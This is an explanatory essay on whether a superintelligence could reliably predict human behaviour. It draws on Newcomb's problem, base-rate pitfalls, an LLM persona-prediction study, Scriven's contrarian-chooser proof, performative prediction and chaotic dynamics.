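# Could a superintelligence reliably predict human behaviour? What logic, physics and missing data allow

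## What reliable prediction means

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether it could reliably predict what people will do depends on logic, physics, the available records of human behaviour, and what "reliably" means. Newcomb's problem, a standard thought experiment in philosophy, assumes a reliable predictor of choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

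The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the usual version of Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, or nothing if it expects two-boxing. The player knows all this, and that the predictor is usually right.

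Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Someone who reasons evidentially treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, and so expects:

- from one box: R × $1,000,000
- from both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The two sums are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, which gives R = 0.5005, so evidential reasoning favours one box when accuracy is above 50.05%. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one.

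Causal decision theorists take both boxes anyway, because the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and nothing the player does now can change that. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough to create Newcomb's problem, and Lewis noted that another person in the same predicament might be accurate enough. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that nearly perfect predictions would require simulating the player's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps any technology. He also describes predictors that would work today by exploiting statistical patterns, with good but far from perfect accuracy. Since "reliable" can cover this whole range, a claim that a superintelligence could reliably predict people should specify how accurate the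 predictions would be.

Reliable prediction also needs a lead time. Neal insists that the player get ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, with pencil and paper if wanted. He rejects a proposal to build the predictor out of brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. This seems right, because detecting a decision already under way differs from predicting how an hour's deliberation will end.

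### The base-rate trap

Suppose that 90% of people take one box, and a machine predicts "one box" for everybody without examining anyone. The machine is right 90% of the time, but it makes the same prediction for a committed two-boxer as for anyone else, so the prediction carries no information about any individual's choice. All of its accuracy comes from the base rate, which is how often a choice occurs in a population.

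If this machine makes the predictions in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is always full. One-boxers collect $1,000,000 and two-boxers collect $1,001,000. The puzzle disappears, because even an evidential reasoner who knows how the machine works should take both boxes. The machine's 90% accuracy is far above the 50.05% threshold, but that threshold assumes R is the same for both kinds of chooser, and this machine is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. Neal makes equal accuracy a condition of the problem for this reason, in reply to a 1975 objection that high overall accuracy does not guarantee it. Lewis had set his threshold on the average of the two accuracies, which for this machine is (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%, just below the required 50.05%.

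The 90% figure is plausible. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the older results. In a controlled experiment in 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box. Of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1974, 483 said they would take one box, as did 26 of 40 participants in 1992. A machine that always predicted "one box" would have been right about 89%, 74% and 65% of the time, respectively.

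*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports an experiment in which researchers used individual participants' computer mouse movements to correctly predict 73% of their decisions before they made them. We can't judge that figure without a base rate, because it would be a real gain over the constant guess for the 1992 group but slightly worse than the constant guess for the magazine's readers.

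The base rate also varies. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports newer experiments in which a majority took one box in the first study, but a majority took both in the second, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could change a prediction already made. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 40% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. A machine tuned on one of these groups would predict another badly.

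A predictor can also gain accuracy by changing the people it predicts. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran Newcomb's problem with an "AI system" that predicted nothing. Players could take only a box that might hold $3 (one-boxing) or take a certain $1 as well (two-boxing). In one study, 201 people played five rounds each. The system forecast one-boxing every time for some players and two-boxing every time for the rest, and players saw the forecast and the result after each round. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although the forecasts stayed the same, because players who kept finding the $3 box empty increasingly took the sure dollar too, as forecast. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might have thought the system was learning about its players.

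### Individuals and aggregates

Individual prediction means forecasting what one person will do on one occasion, while aggregate prediction means forecasting an average, a share or an effect across many people. People can easily mistake success at aggregate prediction for success at individual prediction. A large recent experiment illustrates both kinds of prediction, as well as the base-rate trap.

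For *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues asked 1,511 Serbian adults how they would react to 56 social media posts. Participants could like or dislike a post, comment on it, share it, or choose "no reaction". The team turned each person's survey answers into a written description, gave it to 27 large language models, and told them to react as that person would (other researchers call such a model a digital twin). For each post, they counted how many of the five possible reactions the model had correctly predicted as present or absent.

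The models averaged 70.7% accuracy. A rule that marks every reaction as absent, for every person and every post, would have scored 79.3%, because participants chose barely more than one of the five options per post and "absent" is therefore right about four times in five. Sharing occurred in only 2.78% of cases, so always predicting "no share" would be right 97.2% of the time. The all-absent rule describes a response no participant could have given, since everyone had to pick something and "no reaction" was one of the five options. Because a rule like this can outscore the models, the score is a poor measure of how well they predict behaviour. The paper treats this first study as a way to compare models with one another.

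The figures for likes separate the two kinds of prediction neatly. Participants liked 43.9% of the posts. The models produced likes 45.6% of the time, an aggregate forecast within two percentage points. But on whether a given person liked a given post, they were right in 55.8% of cases, and never predicting a like would have been right in 56.1%. The models had roughly the right number of likes and had largely given them to the wrong people. (Their aggregates were not all so good. They produced dislikes 35.5% of the time, against 19.7% for the participants.)

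The second study was a fairer test. It kept only the cases in which a participant had chosen "like" or "dislike", and the four best models had to predict which. Participants had chosen "like" 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.2, one of the two best performers, was right in 67.0% of cases, so it too did worse than always guessing "like". But this raw score understates how well the model distinguished likes from dislikes. It identified 69.4% of the likes and 61.5% of the dislikes, an average of about 65.5%. Always guessing "like" would identify 100% of the likes and none of the dislikes, an average of 50%. Lewis set the threshold for Newcomb's problem on this average, called balanced accuracy, and the model comfortably exceeds it. When the model predicted a dislike, it was right 46.7% of the time, about one and a half times the base rate of 30.3%.

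Bojić and colleagues rely mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero for any rule that ignores its input. The best language models reached about 0.29. A simple statistical classifier that used the words in the posts and the personal descriptions reached 0.36, but it had the advantage of training on some of the participants' reactions before being tested on the rest, while the language models had seen none. Bojić and colleagues conclude that the language models were in effect classifying text rather than simulating individuals. That is plausible, but a score alone cannot show how a model reached its answers. The result also covers only models from 2025 and earlier, working from short written descriptions, so it sets no upper limit on how well a better predictor could do with the same descriptions.

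### Saying how sure

A forecast can also be a probability, which can be judged on calibration as well as accuracy. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. A predictor can be calibrated without being able to tell people apart. In the population where 90% take one box, for example, a machine that gives everybody a 90% probability of taking one box is perfectly calibrated. A useful predictor has to be calibrated and also has to depart from the base rate when it has good reason to, giving some people 99% and others 20%.

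The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In the like-or-dislike test, a constant forecast of 69.7% for "like" would score about 0.21. The text classifier did slightly better, at 0.20, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.33. Bojić and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the classifier was much better calibrated. That interpretation needs caution because the language models had to answer with only "like" or "dislike". The score treats such an answer as complete certainty, so a model that is wrong a third of the time gets about 0.33, however well it could have estimated its own chance of error. The result does show that a predictor that is right two times in three but always gives complete certainty scores worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

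### Four sources of error

A forecast about a person can fail because of too little computation, too little data, relevant facts that nobody recorded, or chance. These causes call for different remedies, and greater intelligence can fully fix only the lack of computation.

A prediction fails for lack of computation when the predictor had the information it needed but didn't work out what followed from it. In the like-or-dislike test, GPT-5.2 and Grok 3 Mini Fast received identical descriptions of the same people and the same posts. By the study's adjusted estimates, GPT-5.2 was right about 68% of the time and Grok 3 Mini Fast about 56%. Some of that gap may reflect what each model learned in training rather than how well it reasoned, but none of it comes from the information about the participants. A superintelligence would be well suited to reducing such errors, because it could consider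 more hypotheses and follow each one further, up to whatever limits logic and physics set on calculation.

Data run short when the predictor has seen too few cases of the behaviour in question. In the 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 people were one-boxers, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere from roughly 67% to 99%. Thinking harder about those 19 people would not narrow that range much. Intelligence helps indirectly, because a more intelligent predictor can draw on other experiments, learn more from each observation and choose better what to observe next, but it still needs the observations.

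Unrecorded facts are a separate problem because collecting more data of the same kind does not supply them. A survey of ten million people that omits a question about the church will not reveal what a particular respondent thinks of the church. Bojić and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap by arranging posts so that a model sometimes knew the person's attitude to the topic and sometimes did not. For political posts, knowing the attitude raised accuracy on dislikes from 57.0% to 66.0%. The relevant fact helped, whereas longer descriptions in general made almost no difference to the best models in this test. A superintelligence could sometimes infer a missing fact from its traces, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms, or it could ask the person. It could not infer a fact that had left no trace in anything it could examine.

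How much goes unrecorded depends on the setting. In a closed world, such as a computer game, the rules, state and inputs are all on record. In the open world of ordinary life, an event that nobody logged, such as a phone call or a bad night's sleep, can change a choice. The Serbian experiment falls between the two. The researchers knew exactly which posts each participant saw, one at a time and without other people's reactions, but they asked for hypothetical reactions. On a real platform, they note, the order of the feed and other people's visible reactions would also have an effect, and a predictor would need a record of those too.

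An outcome is due to chance if nothing that exists at the time of the forecast determines it. Nozick added a rule to Newcomb's problem for such cases: if the predictor foresees that the player will decide by something like a coin toss, it leaves the opaque box empty. The predictor then doesn't have to foresee how the coin lands. People are also inconsistent when they don't use a coin, and this limits how well any predictor can score (the noise ceiling), although some of what looks like chance may be the effect of facts that nobody recorded. A superintelligence's only advantage in predicting true chance is calibration, such as giving a probability of 50% when that is the actual chance.

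Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor given a stated set of information. New information can reduce it, but better reasoning about the same information cannot. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 33% of the like-or-dislike cases, but the error rate alone is not enough to determine how much of that error was irreducible given the same descriptions. A better score from another predictor with exactly the same information would prove that some of the error was reducible. A failure to improve would prove much less, since every predictor tried so far might share the same weakness.

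## Logical arguments: people who act to defeat a prediction

Some people care more about surprising a predictor than about which option they choose. This may be true of a poker player deciding whether to bluff or a general deciding where to attack. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) argued that such a person can be impossible to predict however much the predictor knows, even if the laws of physics determine everything the person will do. If he was right, no superintelligence could foresee these choices, because the obstacle would be logical rather than a lack of data or computing power.

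Scriven started from forecasts that defeat themselves. An insurance agent looks at a driver's record and turns down their application for collision cover. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and avoid one. The agent never stated the forecast, but the driver could infer it from the refusal.

### Scriven's proof

The person in Scriven's proof is a contrarian chooser, someone who does the opposite of whatever they learn the predictor expects. (With more than two options, "the opposite" means any option except the predicted one.) The proof has three conditions:

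1. The chooser must take one of at least two options, is able to take any of them, and chooses rationally.
2. The chooser values surprising the predictor more than the difference between the best option and the worst. If a surprise is worth $10 and the options are worth $3 and $8, the chooser always prefers the option that the predictor did not expect.
3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose.

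Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser does the same calculation, gets option A, and takes something else, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none, so the predictor cannot deduce a correct one from it. The predictor might still guess correctly, but would have no grounds for confidence in the guess.

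Scriven thought the result was interesting because the predictor in this proof never announces anything. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Everybody knew that a forecaster can spoil a forecast by publishing it, and can avoid this by keeping it secret. But secrecy doesn't work against someone who can reconstruct the forecast.

He did not conclude that contrarian choices have no causes, since someone who studied the case afterwards might explain exactly why the chooser acted that way. Nor did he think that one chooser could defeat every predictor. A person with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions, so if two predictors disagree about which of two buttons someone will press, one of them will be right.

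Scriven proposed a test of whether people can defy any prediction they hear. A predictor says aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. One success proves little, because a perfect predictor might have named the other direction and been right. But if the predictor guesses at random, the chance of never naming the direction that a perfect predictor would have named halves with every trial, and is below one in a thousand after ten. Ten successes in a row are therefore good evidence that people can defy a prediction they have heard. The proof also requires that people can reconstruct a prediction they have not heard, and the test gives no evidence of that.

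A simpler strategy for a contrarian chooser is to let chance decide. If the chooser picks among n options with a device that nobody can predict, the predictor will be right one time in n, however intelligent it is. Scriven imagined an attacker choosing between two cities, and a defender who can stop 75% of attacks on one city by concentrating every missile there. If the attacker chooses at random, the defence works 37.5% of the time, and adding three more cities reduces this to 15%.

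Randomising has nothing to do with the proof, which is about a chooser who uses no chance device and defeats the predictor by calculation. Scriven worked out how much the calculation is worth. A randomiser fails to surprise the predictor one time in n, so reconstructing the prediction gains u/n, where u is the value of a surprise. With two options that is half the value of a surprise, and with twenty it is only 5%. For a choice among many options, then, the coin-tosser does nearly as well as Scriven's ideal reasoner. (How well people randomise in practice is an experimental question, and whether any device is unpredictable in principle is a question for physics.)

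### The Compatibility Premise

A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Richardson and David Lewis, who went on to give the accuracy threshold for Newcomb's problem, replied that the proof depends on a hidden assumption. But they defended Scriven against the common objection that the predictor could work out a prediction and then reverse it. The chooser repeats the predictor's whole calculation, including any reversals, and violates the final prediction however many times the predictor reverses it.

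Their own objection concerns the amount of calculation. The predictor's failure is significant only if it did as well as any predictor could, with perfect data, no mistakes and enough time to finish. Otherwise the proof shows only that this predictor was not good enough for this chooser. The chooser also has to finish calculating, or there is no prediction to violate. But the predictor has to work through the chooser's simulation of the predictor, while the chooser has to work through the predictor's calculation. The amount of calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

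Lewis and Richardson gave the name "Compatibility Premise" to the assumption that both sides can have enough calculation to finish against each other. A toy case shows how it can fail. Let P be the number of steps available to the predictor and C the number available to the chooser, and suppose that each needs at least one step more than the other has:

- the predictor finishes only if P ≥ C + 1
- the chooser finishes only if C ≥ P + 1

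There is a large enough P for any C and a large enough C for any P, but no pair of numbers meets both requirements. Other requirements could be compatible. For example, if each side needed ten steps plus half the number the other has, both could finish with 20 steps each.

The statement "Both can in principle do enough calculation" is ambiguous. It is true if it means that for any chooser there could be a predictor able to do enough calculation, and for any predictor there could be such a chooser. Scriven needs it to mean that a predictor and a chooser can both do enough when they face each other. If they can't, the result depends on which of them can calculate more. If the predictor finishes its calculation and the chooser does not, the chooser never learns what to avoid, and the prediction comes true. If the predictor cannot finish, it has to guess.

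Lewis and Richardson found no reason to accept the premise, and they thought that its leading to Scriven's conclusion was a good reason to reject it. That would hardly have persuaded Scriven. There is a better argument against the premise in the case that matters most here, where physics settles the choice, the predictor's data are true and complete, and its reasoning is flawless. Any prediction it completes must then be correct. But if the chooser also finished, that same prediction would be false, so they cannot both finish. Scriven's other possibility, that the data imply nothing about the choice, is ruled out because complete data about a deterministic world imply what the chooser will do.

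Scriven might try to rescue the proof by giving the chooser unlimited time. The chooser could then put off the decision until the calculation was done, however long it took, and no finite predictor could keep up. Lewis and Richardson answered that a predictor could then be unlimited too. If either finished calculating, the other could eventually finish as well, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. The premise is false only if both calculate for ever, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to grant that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

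Scriven is still right that for every possible predictor there could be a chooser who would defeat it. But he wanted to prove the stronger claim that there could be a single chooser who would defeat every possible predictor.

The part that survives offers little protection to a human being facing a superintelligence, because the chooser who could defeat a superintelligence would have to match its calculations. An unaided person would fail Scriven's third condition twice over, since they wouldn't know what data the machine had and couldn't repeat its calculation if they did. Someone who thinks "it expects me to go left, so I'll go right" has gone through a short piece of reasoning, and a predictor with good enough data about that person could follow the same reasoning to its end. The wish to be contrary is one more fact about the person that the predictor can use. So the proof sets no limit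 on how well a much more powerful predictor could secretly predict people. (It does not follow that the predictor would succeed, since it would still need the data.)

People could make the contest more equal by getting help. Scriven expected choosers to employ observers of their own, and a person who could consult a second superintelligence with the same data might reconstruct the first one's forecasts. A predictor also reveals what it knows when it acts on its predictions. Scriven advised anyone with secret and effective data about an opponent not to use it until the gain was very large, because the opponent would change strategy once it was used. By that reasoning, a system that acted on its forecasts of the same people every day would find it harder to keep predicting them than one that did so once. If other methods fail, the chooser can still use a randomiser.

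### When the chooser hears the prediction

Calculation hardly matters if the chooser learns the prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes an ordinary machine, a box with a red light and a green light. When the box receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and can calculate the whole future from them. Ismael asks what happens if this intelligence has to tell the box which light it will turn on.

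If P is the prediction, with 0 for red and 1 for green, the box then shows 1 − P. The prediction is correct only if P = 1 − P, which gives P = ½, and ½ is neither red nor green. In logical notation, the condition is P = not-P, which no value of P satisfies.

A faster predictor would not do any better. Suppose the predictor must hand over its prediction at noon and the light comes on at one minute past. However much computing power the predictor has, and even if it started work a million years earlier, the box still has a minute to do the opposite. Ismael attributes this to the order of causes, since the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. A predictor could try to hand over its answer too late for the box to react, but it would then be reporting a choice already under way.

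An external predictor, one outside the universe, would not have this problem. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that its forecast would not be an event in the universe, so no box could react to it. Any real superintelligence would be an embedded predictor, meaning that it is part of the world it predicts. Even then, according to Dorst, the failure occurs only if the predictor makes a prediction about the box, the box receives that prediction, and the box does not malfunction. If any of these conditions is not met, a perfect predictor can exist in the same world as the box. For instance, an embedded predictor could write its forecast down and lock it in a drawer, so that the box never receives it.

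Lewis and Richardson were answering Scriven's argument, so Ismael's box does not refute them. They blamed the predictor's failure on a shortage of calculation. Scriven's chooser has to reconstruct a secret prediction, which takes calculation, so the amount available to each side decides the outcome. Ismael's box is given the prediction and only has to reverse it, so even a predictor with unlimited calculation fails. Lewis and Richardson accepted from the start that a contrarian chooser who hears a prediction will violate it. Scriven accepted this too, and thought it did no serious damage to the idea that behaviour is predictable in principle, because the predictor can keep the prediction secret.

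A fixed deadline doesn't extend the result to secret predictions either. If the predictor seals its forecast at noon and a person must choose by 12:01, the person would run out of time before they could reconstruct a superintelligence's forecast.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that even the revealed version doesn't show whether behaviour is predictable. His example is a row of five dominoes, the first about to topple, and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it is out of the way. The predictor can easily work out what will happen in either case. Syrakos then requires the predictor to signal its prediction by placing the block. The slot that props up the last domino means "it will fall", and the other slot means "it will stand". Every signal is therefore false, even though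 the dominoes are still easy to predict. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it.

This seems right, and it also applies to people. Suppose a superintelligence must tell a contrarian woman which of two doors she will use. If it is going to say "left", it may know that she will go right, but it cannot tell her so, because she would then go left.

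Dorst thinks we still need to explain why a predictor with complete knowledge could not exist alongside such a box, and he uses the question to argue for a theory of what laws of nature are. He does not find imprecise measurement a convincing explanation, because an engineer could make the box sturdy enough that a predictor with slightly inaccurate data would still know what the box was about to do. That argument also supports Syrakos's reading, because in simple cases the predictor has all the information it needs and only cannot tell the box the answer.

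Syrakos also describes a limit that applies even without contrarians. A computer cannot predict its own complete future state, because its memory would have to hold everything that the same memory will contain later. This matters a little for predicting people, since a system that talks to them has to allow for what it will say. But it doesn't need a complete forecast of itself for that, because it could decide in advance what to say and keep to it.

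Few people always act to defeat a prediction, as Ismael's box does. Scriven conceded that many remain predictable after hearing the prediction, and gave compulsive people and rational, benevolent people as examples. In Naito and Shirado's experiment, some players even moved towards the forecast. The standard version of Newcomb's problem avoids the difficulty because an opaque box hides the forecast until the player has chosen.

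### Public forecasts about groups

Forecasts of elections, prices and traffic are harder to keep secret, because much of their use depends on people hearing them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting is impossible, because any forecast with enough authority will change the economy it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, disagreed. They distinguished a private prediction, which nobody reacts to, from a public one, which people hear and may act on, and argued that forecasters can allow for a public prediction's effect when they make it.

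An invented poll shows how. Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if no poll appeared, but that the announcement of strong support sends some of them to the underdog:

actual share = 0.6 − 0.2 × announced share

A pollster who announces the private figure of 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 48%. The correct announcement is 50%, because 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is a fixed point, a prediction that stays correct after people hear it and react.

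Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one fixed point exists whenever the outcome has an upper and a lower bound and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Draw a square, with the announced share running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting share running from 0 to 1 up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line showing how people react has to start somewhere on the left edge and end somewhere on the right edge. Nobody can draw it without either touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. (Real electorates change by whole votes, so the line is really a staircase, but if each step is a single vote the forecast can still come within one vote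 of the result.)

The theorem contradicts Morgenstern's claim that such forecasts are impossible, though they can still do harm. In the example, the pollster correctly announced 50%, but publishing the poll lowered the candidate's share by ten points and turned a clear win into a tie.

Continuity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Scriven objected that people often react to who is winning, and the apparent winner changes abruptly at 50%. Suppose a candidate will get 55% of the vote if the pollster announces a figure of 50% or less, but a tenth of the electorate will desert the candidate if the figure is higher, leaving 45%. No announcement can then be correct. If only 3% of the electorate would desert, the pollster could announce 52% and be right.

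The two-door problem is an extreme case of this, because the chooser has no option between left and right. Announcing a probability sometimes helps. Scriven suggested that a contrarian who heard a forecast of "left 70% of the time" could go left 30% of the time. That rule has a fixed point, since a forecast of 50% would be correct. But if the chooser always takes whichever door the predictor calls less likely, there is no fixed point unless they toss a coin when the forecast is exactly 50%.

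### What the forecaster has to know

A proof that a fixed point exists does not show how to find it. The pollster in the example needs to know that support would be 60% without a poll and how strongly voters react to one. Scriven pointed out that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing both when the voters do not. A single contrarian voter with enough money could repeat the poll, estimate the reaction and upset an exact forecast. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over this voter as it had in Scriven's original contest.

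The forecaster must also know how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's model has a different fixed point for every level of belief. In the polling example, suppose many voters distrust the pollster, so only half of the expected reaction occurs. The actual share is then 0.6 − 0.1 × the announced share. Announcing 50% would produce 55%, and the correct announcement would be about 54.5%.

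These quantities are hard to estimate. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong the underdog effect is, and on the strength of the opposite bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leader. Better reasoning might resolve some of these differences, but a forecaster would mainly need records of how similar people reacted to earlier forecasts.

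In Palacio-Vera's own model, the problem is easier in some groups than in others. The model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With a large enough share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people believe it. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. If all the depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money, they withdraw it, so a superintelligence they trusted completely could be right about a bank run without understanding anything about them.

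In some markets, even continuous-looking behaviour does not guarantee that a correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence, because it does not depend on the forecaster's intelligence.

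### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction, which covers any prediction that influences its own target. The economists had considered one central forecast that moved a whole market, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and each prediction can affect the person it is about. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video platform prominently displays a video that its model predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

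Engineers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining the model on new data, and in favourable cases this finds a fixed point without anyone knowing the formula for the reaction. Suppose the election in the first example were repeated, and each time the pollster announced the previous result as the forecast. If the first forecast were 60%, the actual shares would be 48%, 50.4% and 49.92%, each a fifth as far from 50% as the forecast before it. If voters reacted by 1.2 points instead of 0.2 to each point of announced support, every correction would overshoot by more than the last.

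Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's general condition is that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how steeply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes those settings. The theorem assumes that the same model produces the same behaviour every time engineers deploy it. People who remember earlier forecasts or learn how the model works may break this assumption.

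A stable model may still be a poor one. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the data that it produced, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers. A model is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the behaviour it causes. Stability and optimality differ because a model can reduce error either by learning, which means fitting people as they currently are, or by steering, which means changing what people do so that they become easier to predict.

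Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can do without continuity by randomising its forecasts. In his example, an event happens slightly more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and slightly less often if the forecast is higher:

- if the forecast p is at most 0.5, the true chance is p + 0.01
- if the forecast p is above 0.5, the true chance is p − 0.01

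No single forecast is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and a figure just above it. The event then happens about 51% of the time after the lower forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one, so the errors cancel and the average forecast equals the average outcome.

Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts of this kind for any reaction, as long as the outcomes are bounded. The algorithm doesn't need to know the reaction in advance, because it can learn from repeated rounds of forecasts and results, and the remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. This is a strong answer to Morgenstern, but it guarantees only a form of calibration. Anyone who checked the 50% forecasts separately from the slightly higher ones would find both off by about a percentage point.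 The result also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of what an individual contrarian will do on one occasion.

Calibrated forecasts can also be poor predictions. In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecaster always says roughly 50% and has a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as someone forecasting tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster who always announced 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.01. Always announcing 100% would make it happen 99% of the time and score equally well. Either forecaster would score much better without understanding people any better, because the forecasts push people to an extreme where they are easy to predict.

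If millions of people heard a superintelligence's forecasts, its record would have the same ambiguity. A high score could come from foresight, influence or both. A fairer test would keep some forecasts sealed until people had acted and prevent the system from influencing them in other ways.

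## Physical arguments: chaos, noise and the brain

Logically, a predictor with complete data about a person could be right every time if it kept its forecasts secret. Physics limits how complete the data can be. Nobody can measure a brain perfectly, and in chaotic systems a tiny error in the starting measurements soon ruins a forecast. The gap between two almost identical starting states grows exponentially until they are no more alike than states picked at random.

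*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that parts of the human brain are chaotic, as the weather is. Simulations of the atmosphere work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from local climate records. If parts of the brain are also chaotic, even a superintelligence could not predict some of what people do, because it too would have to start from imperfect measurements.

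### Pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how fast errors grow in a simplified game. Three round discs of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces from disc to disc at constant speed. Suppose its path lies a tiny distance d to one side of where the predictor believes it is:

1. The ball hits a slightly different point on the disc, where the surface faces a direction that differs by at least d/R (in radians).
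2. The ball rebounds as light does from a mirror, so its new direction is off by twice that angle, or 2d/R.
3. While the ball crosses the gap to the next disc, the error grows to at least L × 2d/R, which is 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) grows to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so the predictor can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Better reasoning would not help, because the geometry is already easy.

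Measuring better does help, but not much. The number of bounces before the error reaches 2 cm is log(2 cm ÷ starting error) ÷ log 5:

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ m (a tenth of a millimetre) | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ m | 7.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision makes only about four more bounces predictable. Weather forecasting may follow the same pattern. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this took exponentially more computing power.

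The last row of the table corrects a mistake in the AI Impacts calculation, which stops at an atom's width because Heninger takes this to be the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing a ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, but the effect shrinks as the mass grows. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the limit is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ m, so the maximum number of predictable bounces should be about 22. The mistake hardly affects Heninger's argument, since a launch ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

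A chaotic system's Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a fixed factor, usually e (about 2.7). A forecast can last for many Lyapunov times if the starting data are exact enough. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables. The best methods, large machine-learning models with no built-in knowledge of such systems, forecast accurately for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 26 billion over that period, so forecasts of this length need starting data accurate to about ten digits, which can be computed from a simple set of equations but can't be measured in a brain.

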